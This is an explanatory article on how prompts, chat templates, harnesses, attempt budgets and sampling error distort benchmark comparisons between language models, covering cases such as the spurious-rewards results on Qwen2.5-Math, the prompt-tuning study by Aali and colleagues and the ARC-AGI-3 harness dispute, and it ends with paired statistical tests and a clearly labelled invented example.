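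The Spurious Rewards team replied that its results hold across several prompts. This probably means that training still helps under other prompts, but by different amounts. A constant gain of 21.4 points is unlikely, because it would take a model that starts at 68.8% to 90.2%. The follow-up post links to released models, so others can now run the test that the critics could not. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points.

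### Template adaptation and memorized questions

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with random rewards and saw the same jump in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. They noticed that training mostly raised the model to the level it had already reached without a template. Like Liu and colleagues, they had measured it at only 50.6% with Qwen's template, so they attribute much of the apparent gain to the model learning to use the template. Qwen's instruction-tuned version, which had already learned the template, scored 82.2% with it and 83.6% without it, and gained little from the same training.

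Random rewards kept raising the Qwen base model's score but not Llama's, so Wu and colleagues looked for a second cause. They suspected that Qwen's developers had unknowingly included the test questions in its training data. To check, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and gave the correct final answer for 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench questions from May 2025, after Qwen2.5-Math's release, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

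These results are strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the MATH-500 questions. With the chat template, Qwen answered only 20.2% of the same incomplete questions, so the template seems to suppress memorized answers as well as reasoning. The 72.2% score for the bare question therefore probably overstates how well Qwen solves new problems. That score is still a useful baseline for a trained version tested on MATH-500, because training may recover the same memorized answers.

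A rerun on newer questions can help separate recall from reasoning. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. On a 30-question test, 4.5 points is between one and two questions.

Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen on them. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. They concluded that contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, was the main reason random rewards had worked on MATH-500. But the experiment doesn't isolate contamination as the cause, because the task and the reward also changed. The new problems were long calculations with decimal answers, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

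Later papers disagree about the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training questions don't overlap with Qwen's listed sources, because none of its datasets are among them. But this doesn't rule out leaked test questions, which Wu and colleagues found. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorization inside the model, but it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. Learning to use a template could cause the same change, so this definition partly assumes the conclusion.

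### Format correction in the one-example paper

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models on a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, repeated many times. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, and the 7B version's rose from 51.0% to 79.2%. One problem can teach very little mathematics, so the training may have mostly corrected the format of the answers. An appendix to the paper tests this explanation in several ways.

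In one test, the researchers rewarded the 1.5B model for any answer the scoring program could read, whether right or wrong. In another, they left the models untrained and put the training problem in the prompt as a worked example, with a solution the model had written. They also tried the four worked examples Qwen's developers use.

| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
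| Untrained, no examples | 36.0 | 51.0 |
| Untrained, Qwen's four examples | 49.8 | 59.2 |
| Untrained, the training problem as an example | 59.0 | 75.4 |
| Trained with a reward for format only | 65.4 | – |
| Trained with a reward for correct answers | 72.8 | 79.2 |

For the smaller model, the format reward produced 29.4 points of the 36.8-point gain, or 80%. For the larger model, one worked example in the prompt produced 24.4 points of the 28.2-point gain, or 87%, without any training. Wang and colleagues concluded that format correction explains much of the improvement but not all, because training on correct answers still gave the highest average score.

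Their figures support this conclusion better for the 1.5B model than for the 7B one. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the trained 1.5B model averaged 35.0%, compared with 25.5% for the untrained model with the worked example. For the 7B model, the averages were 40.2% and 37.4%, and the untrained model with the example scored higher on three of the six benchmarks.

The remaining gap is less certain because of how the researchers chose the trained model. They saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, up to 50 for the 7B model, and reported the one with the best average on the test benchmarks. The untrained model had only one version to test, so this selection favors the trained model and could account for some of its 2.8-point lead in the average. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of questions would remove this advantage.

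The term "format correction" may also understate the problem the researchers found. Better answer extraction would not have raised the 1.5B model's MATH-500 baseline, even though only 60% of its outputs had a boxed answer before training, compared with over 95% afterward. When a second language model looked for the correct answer anywhere in the untrained model's outputs, it found one in 35.8%, almost the same as the original score of 36.0%.

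The untrained Qwen models often didn't reach a correct answer. About 40% of the 1.5B model's outputs and 20% of the 7B model's ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model. Training, or a good worked example, may have helped mainly by getting Qwen to finish its solutions. Finishing more solutions is an improvement for anyone who uses the model with the original prompt, but it isn't evidence that the model learned new mathematics.

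### Which gains survived a common rerun

The most useful evidence comes from rerunning both the old and the new model. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran a large set of open models on six mathematics benchmarks, using the same harness for every model, sampling settings chosen for each method, and a suitable template. They limited output to 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for the Qwen2.5-Math models. They averaged each score over ten seeds on the three smallest benchmarks and three seeds on the others.

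The table includes four of the trained models. The first two started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. OpenThinker was trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions instead of rewarding it for its own.

| Accuracy before → after training (%) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 (reinforcement learning) | 28.7 → 29.7 | 84.9 → 84.2 | 52.4 → 51.8 |
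| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 28.7 → 37.0 | 84.9 → 87.8 | 52.4 → 55.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B (reinforcement learning) | 20.7 → 28.0 | 64.3 → 79.4 | 29.0 → 43.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B (supervised fine-tuning) | 12.3 → 30.5 | 77.1 → 88.3 | 38.7 → 55.6 |

OpenRS, the project behind Open-RS3, reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In their rerun, Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement for any of its three models. DeepScaleR and Oat-Zero still showed substantial gains, as did most of the models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

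The OpenRS gain disappeared for a different reason than much of the *Spurious Rewards* gain did. The trained model, Open-RS3, fell from a published 46.7% on AIME 2024 to 29.7% in the rerun. A team that had rerun only the baseline would have compared its 28.7% with the published 46.7% and reported an 18-point gain. Both models therefore need to go through the same process, even when the new model already has a score.

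Chance may explain part of that fall. The published 46.7% is 14 questions out of 30, which suggests a single run, although Hochlehnert and colleagues list OpenRS as using 32 answers per question. In their reruns, Open-RS3's scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so chance alone would rarely put a single run 17 points above the average. Different settings, or choosing the best run or saved copy of the model, could have added to the difference.

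The remaining gains also depend on the baseline. Oat-Zero's 15.1-point gain on MATH-500 starts from 64.3%, but the untrained model scored 69.0% without a template in Liu and colleagues' tests and 72.2% in Wu and colleagues'. Against those scores, Oat-Zero's 79.4% is a gain of 7 to 10 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledged that Qwen2.5-Math may do better without a template, so even their careful rerun may have underestimated the untrained model.

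Some gains were even smaller on newer questions. On AIME 2025, Oat-Zero scored 8.8%, almost the same as the untrained model's 8.7%, while DeepScaleR improved from 22.3% to 30.3% and OpenThinker from 7.3% to 26.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had overfitted to older benchmarks and that supervised fine-tuning generalizes better. But OpenThinker learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so its gains may come from those solutions as much as from the training method.

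### Matching the number of attempts

A rerun can handle prompts correctly and still favor one model by giving it more attempts at each question. The common measure pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k answers is correct. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the question rises to 94% with eight attempts (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94).

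Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe a recurring mismatch in which papers report pass@k for the trained model but allow the untrained one far fewer attempts. Some of the reported gain then comes from the extra attempts. They recommend using the same k for both models and plotting accuracy against k, because the trained model's lead with one attempt may shrink when both models get many.

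They also reran several trained models with 32 answers per question and averaged the results. The table gives four of their AIME 2024 scores.

| AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Published | Rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.70 | 30.94 | 15.76 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.33 | 31.46 | 7.87 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.10 | 38.54 | 4.56 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.00 | 51.56 | −1.56 |

For Open-RS3 and DeepScaleR, these results are within 2 points of Hochlehnert and colleagues' averages, so two separate reruns show that the published scores were too high. Across the 14 comparisons in Tu and colleagues' main table, however, eight published scores were higher than the reruns and six were lower. The table covers only trained models, so it doesn't show how much their leads over untrained models would change in a rerun.

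The budget argument is sound for pass@k, but Tu and colleagues are wrong to use it to explain the 7.87-point difference for STILL-3. STILL-3's developers averaged 64 answers per question and Tu and colleagues averaged 32, but averaging more answers makes a score steadier without making it higher. The difference must have another cause, perhaps the prompt or the answer extraction.

Unlike averaging, a majority vote usually raises a score. A paper that compares a majority vote over 64 answers from the new model with the average score of 64 answers from the old one has matched the number of answers but not the way of combining them.

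## Choosing between one shared prompt and the best prompt for each model

When researchers can rerun the old model, they can either give both models the same prompt or search for the prompt on which each model scores highest. Both methods seem fair, but the first compares the models on one prompt and the second compares their best scores, so the two methods can rank the models differently.

### What each rule measures

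The shared-prompt rule compares models by S(new, p) − S(old, p), where both models use the same setup p. This difference shows how the models compare when a user sends them the same text, which is what a company needs to know if it wants to replace one model with another without rewriting its prompts. The rule also gives evaluators fewer chances to help a model they favor. Stanford's HELM project had a further reason for using simple, generic prompts. According to *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), HELM's creators wanted to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations".

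A shared prompt can still favor one model. On GSM8K, Mathstral beat Llama-3.1-8B when the prompt contained only the question but lost when the prompt also included the dataset's worked examples, although both models received the same prompt in each comparison. A team also meets the shared-prompt rule if it develops a prompt for its own model and then runs the baseline with it, as Google did when it tested GPT-4 with the 32-chain method.

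Under the best-prompt rule, each model gets the setup that suits it, and the comparison becomes

max S(new, p) − max S(old, p)

where each maximum covers all the setups that someone tried with that model. This estimates what each model can do for a user who takes the trouble to prompt it well, which is closer to what most people mean when they call one model better at mathematics than another. It also protects the old model from a prompt it handles badly, like the R1 template that left Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 0.0% on MATH-500.

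Using the best prompt for each model can mislead when one model gets more effort than the other. Trying more prompts can raise a model's best score but never lower it, so a team that spends a month on its own model and an afternoon on the baseline will probably find a larger gain for its own. The search behind Medprompt+ was one-sided in this way because Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra.

Searching for the best prompt can also fit the prompt to the test questions. Suppose two models would each average 80% on GPQA-Diamond with any prompt. A single score on the benchmark's 198 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If chance affected each prompt's score independently, a team that tried 16 prompts with its own model and kept the highest score would, on average, report a score about 5 points (1.8 standard errors) too high. The real inflation is smaller because all 16 prompts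 are tested on the same questions, but it still favors the model tested with more prompts.

### An equal tuning budget

Researchers can reduce both problems by tuning the prompts for both models with the same budget, on questions kept out of the final test. Each model gets the same list of candidate prompts, or the same search program with the same number of trials. For each model, the researchers choose the prompt that scores highest on the tuning questions, run the model with it on the test questions, and publish the result whatever it is. The candidates for both models should include the baseline's original prompt and the one written for the new model, so that neither model scores lower because an obvious option wasn't tried.

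Choosing a prompt on a separate tuning set keeps lucky tuning scores from inflating the test result, but the choice can still be poor if the tuning set is small. With 100 tuning questions and a model that answers 80% of them correctly, each prompt's score has a standard error of 4 points, so a search will often miss a prompt that is really two or three points better.

Equal tuning effort is harder to define. The number of candidate prompts is easy to count, but it leaves out the hours someone spent reading wrong answers and rewriting the instruction. A developer who has worked with the new model for months already knows how to prompt it, and giving both models the same number of trials doesn't remove that advantage. Readers can better judge whether the effort was equal if the paper reports the number of candidates and tuning questions for each model and explains where the candidates came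 from. Aali and colleagues also suggest reporting the search budget, because they worry that evaluators will otherwise keep adjusting prompts to climb a leaderboard.

### Six models and five prompting methods

Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks to see how much HELM's comparisons depend on its use of a single prompt. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA, GSM8K and four medical ones, including MedCalc-Bench, which tests calculations based on a patient's notes.

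They used five prompting methods. The first, HELM's own prompt, had no worked examples and no request to reason. The second put the same instruction into the layout of DSPy, a framework for building and tuning prompts, and the third added a request to reason step by step. The last two, BFRS and MIPROv2, also searched for good worked examples.

BFRS runs the model on training questions and saves the outputs that score well. It tries random sets of these as worked examples, scores each set on separate validation questions, and returns the best one. MIPROv2 also uses a language model to write new instructions, and uses the results of earlier trials to decide which combination to try next. BFRS had 16 trials and MIPROv2 had 13, with at most three examples per prompt. Neither program used the test questions, and even the most expensive search cost less than $10. So within each method, every model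 had roughly the equal budget described above.

| Average over seven benchmarks (%) | HELM's prompt | Shared step-by-step prompt | Best of the five methods | Gain from best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 7.0 |
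| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

The models gained about 6 points on average when each used its best prompting method. o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, gained the least, presumably because it already reasoned under HELM's prompt. The models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Aali and colleagues conclude that leaderboards should report scores under several prompts.

Their figures also show that replacing HELM's prompt with a better shared prompt raised scores far more than tuning a separate prompt for each model. Asking every model to reason step by step produced 5.7 of the 6 points. In a controlled test on MedCalc-Bench, Aali and colleagues kept the instructions and examples fixed and changed only whether the prompt asked for reasoning. GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without the request and 26.8% with it. Qwen3 4B went from 8.7% to 21.7%, and its scores varied less from one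 prompt to another. The six models finish in the same order in all three score columns of the table, so the changes in rank on individual benchmarks didn't carry over to the averages.

A search program that helps one model can hurt another, and two programs can have opposite effects on the same model. On MMLU-Pro, BFRS raised Llama's score from 64.7% to 68.5%, while MIPROv2 lowered it to 56.5%. MIPROv2 had only 35 validation questions for this benchmark, which may explain why it chose a worse prompt. Aali and colleagues also tried a third program, GEPA, on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o led Qwen3 4B by 18.1 points when GEPA chose the prompts, but by only 0.1 points when MIPROv2 did. Two teams could therefore each give these models an equal tuning budget and still report very different gaps if they used different search programs.

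### Which reversals hold up

The paper highlights several pairs of models whose order changed. In the table below, a negative lead means the first model named was behind.

| Benchmark and models | Lead with HELM's prompt (points) | Lead with each model's best method (points) | 95% margin of error on each score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro: Claude 3.7 Sonnet over o3 Mini | −0.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 to 3.1 |
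| MedCalc-Bench: Claude 3.7 Sonnet over o3 Mini | −13.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro: Qwen3 4B over Llama 3.3 70B | −19.8 | 0.1 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| GSM8K: GPT-4o over Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.9 | 6.5 | 1.9 to 2.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini beat Claude 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt, but Claude beat o3 Mini 80.6% to 78.4% when each used its best method. Both leads are smaller than the margins of error, so this reversal could easily be chance. Claude's lead is larger when the two models share a prompt that asks for reasoning, at 3.5 points with the plain step-by-step prompt and 4.5 with MIPROv2, because o3 Mini scored slightly worse with every prompt of this kind. These larger leads are better evidence for Claude than the published reversal, though still not strong.

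On MedCalc-Bench, Claude's final lead of 0.6 points could easily be chance, but o3 Mini also lost a 13-point lead, and that change is far too large to be chance. The same is true of Qwen3 4B and Llama on MMLU-Pro, where a gap of almost 20 points closed. Both results are better described as the models drawing level than as swapping places.

Gemini's original lead over GPT-4o on GSM8K may have been noise, but GPT-4o's final lead is clearly larger than the margins of error. GPT-4o also led without a tuned prompt. When Aali and colleagues moved HELM's instruction into DSPy's layout, without asking for reasoning, GPT-4o rose to 84.6% and Gemini fell to 77.3%.

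The paper's method selection also favors high scores. The search programs chose their prompts on separate validation questions, but Aali and colleagues then took the highest of the five test scores for each model. HELM's own prompt is one of the five, so the "best" score can never be lower than the baseline. Taking the highest score hardly affects the average gain, since the shared step-by-step prompt alone gave 5.7 points, but it could easily determine which model leads by one or two points on a single benchmark. Aali and colleagues could have avoided this bias by also using the validation questions to choose among the five methods.

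Aali and colleagues also capped outputs at under 200 tokens, which is another reason for caution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best GSM8K score was 84.0%, well below the 91.9% of Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. If Claude wrote longer solutions than Qwen, the cap may have lowered its score more.

Aali and colleagues also make a comparison of the kind they warn about. With a tuned prompt, Qwen3 4B scored 78.8% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and they compare this with HELM's public scores of 78.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81.7% for GPT-4o. The comparison illustrates, as they intended, how competitive a small model can look with a structured prompt. But nobody had tuned the prompts for the other models, so it isn't evidence that Qwen follows instructions better than DeepSeek-R1.

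### ARC-AGI-3 before the dispute

The two rules openly conflicted in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. Each turn, the model receives the game's current state as text and chooses an action. Its score depends on how far it gets and on how few actions it needs compared with people.

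ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, at first required every model on the official leaderboard to use the same system message and run without a custom-built harness. The Decoder reported that the rule was meant to make the benchmark measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who built software around it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

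The shared system message affected models differently. In a June thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize explained that GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only the name of an action. Other models wrote out their reasoning in their replies, which the harness carried forward to later turns. ARC Prize reworded the message to tell models explicitly that their context would carry forward. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Their scores therefore come from an older prompt but appear under the same benchmark name.

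### OpenAI's change of settings

In July, ARC Prize's official score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 7.8%. OpenAI examined some of the model's attempts and concluded that the harness was causing much of its confusion.

OpenAI's models reason in private messages before they act, and the official harness discarded these messages after every action. By the fiftieth turn, for example, Sol had a record of its earlier moves and brief visible notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of early moves.

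OpenAI built a version of the harness that kept private reasoning from turn to turn. When the conversation grew too long, a setting called compaction summarized the old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

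This change altered the context Sol received at each turn, whereas ARC Prize's correction in June depended on rewording the instructions. Two runs can therefore use identical instructions and still give the model very different prompts by the middle of a game. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so its scores don't show how much each one contributed.

OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. A harness that removes the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions its users rarely encounter. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and it looked for a better setup only after seeing a poor result. But the two settings it used already existed and any developer could turn them on, so it had much less room to fit the setup to the test.

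The comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was weaker. In *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's official score of 30.2%. Sol had played the public games in OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5 had played ARC Prize's semi-private games in the official harness. When both models played the semi-private games in the official harness, Opus 5 led by 22.4 points.

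Nobody can reliably convert a public score into a semi-private one. ARC Prize said in its June thread that it had deliberately made the public games easier, and Sol's official scores of 13.3% and 7.8% fit that description. But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as the harder set.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed. General API settings were acceptable if their developers hadn't made them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user could turn them on. He conceded that letting each provider use different settings created "a potential parity issue", but could accept this as long as evaluators reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took his reply as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The publication also asked whether ARC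 Prize had used an older kind of OpenAI interface without features that Claude's interface already offered, which would mean that the shared harness tested the models under less equal conditions than it appeared to.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carried forward only the visible notes that Astra selected. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning and used compaction for long conversations.

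| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The usual summary of these results, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the highest-scoring effort setting in each harness. At maximum effort in both, the difference is 35.9 points. ARC Prize runs each test only once, but a gap of this size at every effort level can't plausibly be luck. The higher scores didn't come from spending more either, because the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level. Its runs cost $17,332 to $23,457, compared with $26,098 to $49,791 for the Standard runs.

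Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Within the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning than with low effort, and only slightly worse than with medium. This may be because Astra wrote more of its thinking in the visible notes when it couldn't reason privately, and the harness kept those notes.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. The harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with only that information and its own notes. The Provider Adapter instead measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize decided to publish both scores from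 then on and label each with its harness.

Having both sets of scores is better than having only one. The Standard scores alone would make Astra look far less capable than it is for someone who uses the ordinary API features. But the Provider Adapter scores all fall between 96.7% and 99.9%, so they barely distinguish strong models. The Standard harness still separates them, although it partly measures how well a model takes notes.

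Publishing both scores doesn't fully solve the parity problem, because some harnesses give a model more help than its provider's own features do. Claude Opus 5 reportedly scored 99.95% with Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, compared with its official score of 30.16%. The harness logs every move in a file that the model can consult before writing its next plan. The higher score presumably comes from the public games, since outsiders can't run the semi-private ones. Even so, comparing Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's official 30.16% sets a model that had help with its memory against one that had much less.

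ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that lets a model write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other small programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers didn't have such tools.

### Did the Standard harness change between the two tests?

The most widely quoted comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the scores came from different harnesses and acknowledged that TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%. The gap falls from 92.1 points to 54.9, which is still very large.

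The smaller gap reflects a fair comparison only if the Standard harness stayed the same from July to September. The only documented change to its wording is the new system message, which ARC Prize introduced on June 1, before it tested either model. OpenAI's July description of the official harness also matches ARC Prize's September description of the Standard harness: both mention visible notes that carry forward, and neither includes private reasoning from earlier turns. ARC Prize's report on Astra mentions no revision in between. The two models therefore probably received the same kind of prompt, but confirming this requires comparing the versions of ARC Prize's public code used for the two runs.

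Sol and Astra may have had different spending limits. In June ARC Prize planned a hard limit on the cost of each game, and its policy allows no more than $10,000 for a semi-private run, but every Astra run cost more than that. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that unfinished tasks count as incorrect, so a limit that stopped Sol early but not Astra would have widened the gap. The limit would have had to end a great many of Sol's games early to explain most of a 55-point difference, but Sol's score should still be reported with its cost and any games that ended at the limit.

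Scores also need to keep their labels when people copy them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same ARC-AGI-3 column, and the table has no column for the harness. It also lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to a provider adapter. Anthropic's models go from 30.16% for Opus 5 in July to 97.72% for Fable 5.2 in November. Readers need to find out which harness produced each of those two scores before treating the difference as four months' progress.

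## Estimating how much of the gap the prompt explains

The measured gap between a pair of models differs between ARC Prize's two harnesses, and might well differ again with a third. Changing the prompt can likewise change the gap on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. To estimate how much of a published gap comes from the prompt, researchers have to run both models with a set of prompts. They also have to allow for chance, which can move a score on a benchmark of a few hundred questions about as much as a new prompt can.

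### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every model answers the same questions under every prompt, and the researchers repeat each combination with several seeds. With two models, ten prompts, 200 questions and four seeds, this requires 16,000 outputs. As before, S(m, p) is the score of model m under prompt p, here averaged over questions and seeds, and P is the number of prompts.

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
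|---|---|---|
| Average score | A(m) = (1/P) Σ S(m, p), summed over all prompts | How the model does with a typical prompt from the set |
| Best-prompt score | B(m) = max S(m, p) | How it does with the prompt that suits it best |
| Spread | R(m) = max S(m, p) − min S(m, p) | How far the prompt can move its score |
| Interaction at prompt p | I(p) = [S(new, p) − S(old, p)] − [A(new) − A(old)] | How much prompt p favours the new model, compared with the average prompt |

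*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proposed reporting both the average and the best-prompt score, because someone who will build one fixed prompt into a product needs the best-prompt score, while the average better describes the model in general. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, two small models tied for first place at 74% with their best prompts but averaged 17% and 15% over all the prompts.

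The averages also give a way to divide up a published gap:

S(new, p_new) − S(old, p_old) = [A(new) − A(old)] + [S(new, p_new) − A(new)] − [S(old, p_old) − A(old)]

The first bracket is the average gap between the models. The second is how many points the new model scores above its own average when it uses its original prompt, and the third is the same for the old model. Subtracting the third from the second gives the part of the gap that comes from the choice of prompts. Splitting the gap with only the two original prompts can give two different answers, as it did for Gemini and GPT-4. This formula gives only one, though it depends on which prompts are in the set.

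The repeated runs need different seeds. *Evaluation is All You Need*, a June 2025 study of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reports a test in which each model ran 16 times with the same seed. For the smallest model, the average score stopped changing after the first run in 37 of 48 cases and after the second in the other 11. Averaging 16 runs like these gives little more information than a single run.

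### Sampling error and paired questions

A single GPQA-Diamond score near 77% has a standard error of 3 points. If two such scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points, and a 95% interval extends about 8.3 points either way.

Chance matters even more on AIME, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* reports 64 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, all with the same prompt. Scores ranged from 20.0% (6 correct answers) to 43.3% (13 correct answers).

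Comparing the models question by question reduces the error. The 4.2-point figure treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, but both models took the same test, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the old model's score from the new model's on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences:

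SE = √(Var(d) / n)

Here d is the difference on one question and n is the number of questions. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing lowers the standard error on GPQA-Diamond from 4.2 points to 3.0. Without pairing, the same precision would require twice as many questions.

When each model gives one answer per question under a single prompt, McNemar's test does this comparison by counting. It ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number that only the new model got right, and c the number that only the old model got right. If the models were equally good, b and c should be about the same, so the test calculates

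χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is below about 25, an exact version of the test that treats each of these questions as a coin toss is safer.

Sampling more answers per question also helps. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer to two cuts the variance of the model's score by a third, and four answers cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test. Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the randomness, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the differences between questions larger.

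### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team reports that its new model scores 80.0% on a 200-question benchmark, using a prompt without worked examples (prompt 3 below). It compares this with a published baseline of 71.5%, which the old model got with a few-shot prompt (prompt 9), and announces a gain of 8.5 points. Another group then runs both models with these two prompts and eight others, taking one answer per question, and happens to reproduce both scores exactly.

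| Prompt | Worked examples | New model (%) | Old model (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 78.0 | 70.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | No | 76.5 | 72.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | No | 80.0 | 71.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | No | 79.0 | 73.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | No | 78.5 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| 6 | Yes | 74.0 | 73.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | Yes | 77.5 | 74.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | Yes | 72.0 | 75.0 | −3.0 |
| 9 | Yes | 75.5 | 71.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | Yes | 79.0 | 77.0 | 2.0 |
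| Average | | 77.0 | 73.0 | 4.0 |

The gap between the models' average scores is 4.0 points. With the prompts used in the original comparison, the new model scored 3.0 points above its average and the old model scored 1.5 points below its average, so the choice of prompts accounts for 4.5 of the 8.5 points. With their best prompts, the models scored 80.0% and 77.0%, a gap of 3.0 points, though both scores are probably a little too high because the group picked the best prompts using the same questions. The spread is 8.0 points for the new model and 7.0 for the old.

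Under prompt 3, the new model got 160 questions right and the old model 142. Suppose the new model got 30 questions right that the old model missed, and the old model got 12 right that the new model missed. McNemar's test then gives (30 − 12)² / 42 = 7.7, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0055. Prompt 3 has the largest gap of the ten, and if the group picked it for that reason, it should multiply the p-value by ten to allow for the choice. The result, 0.055, is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Under prompt 8, where the old model is ahead, suppose the corresponding counts are 17 for the new model and 23 for the old. The test statistic is then 0.9, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

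To get an interval for the average gap, the group averages each question's ten differences, which gives 200 numbers. If their standard deviation is 0.25, the standard error is 0.25/√200, or 1.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points. The new model is probably better on these ten prompts, but the gain could be anywhere from trivial to nearly as large as advertised.

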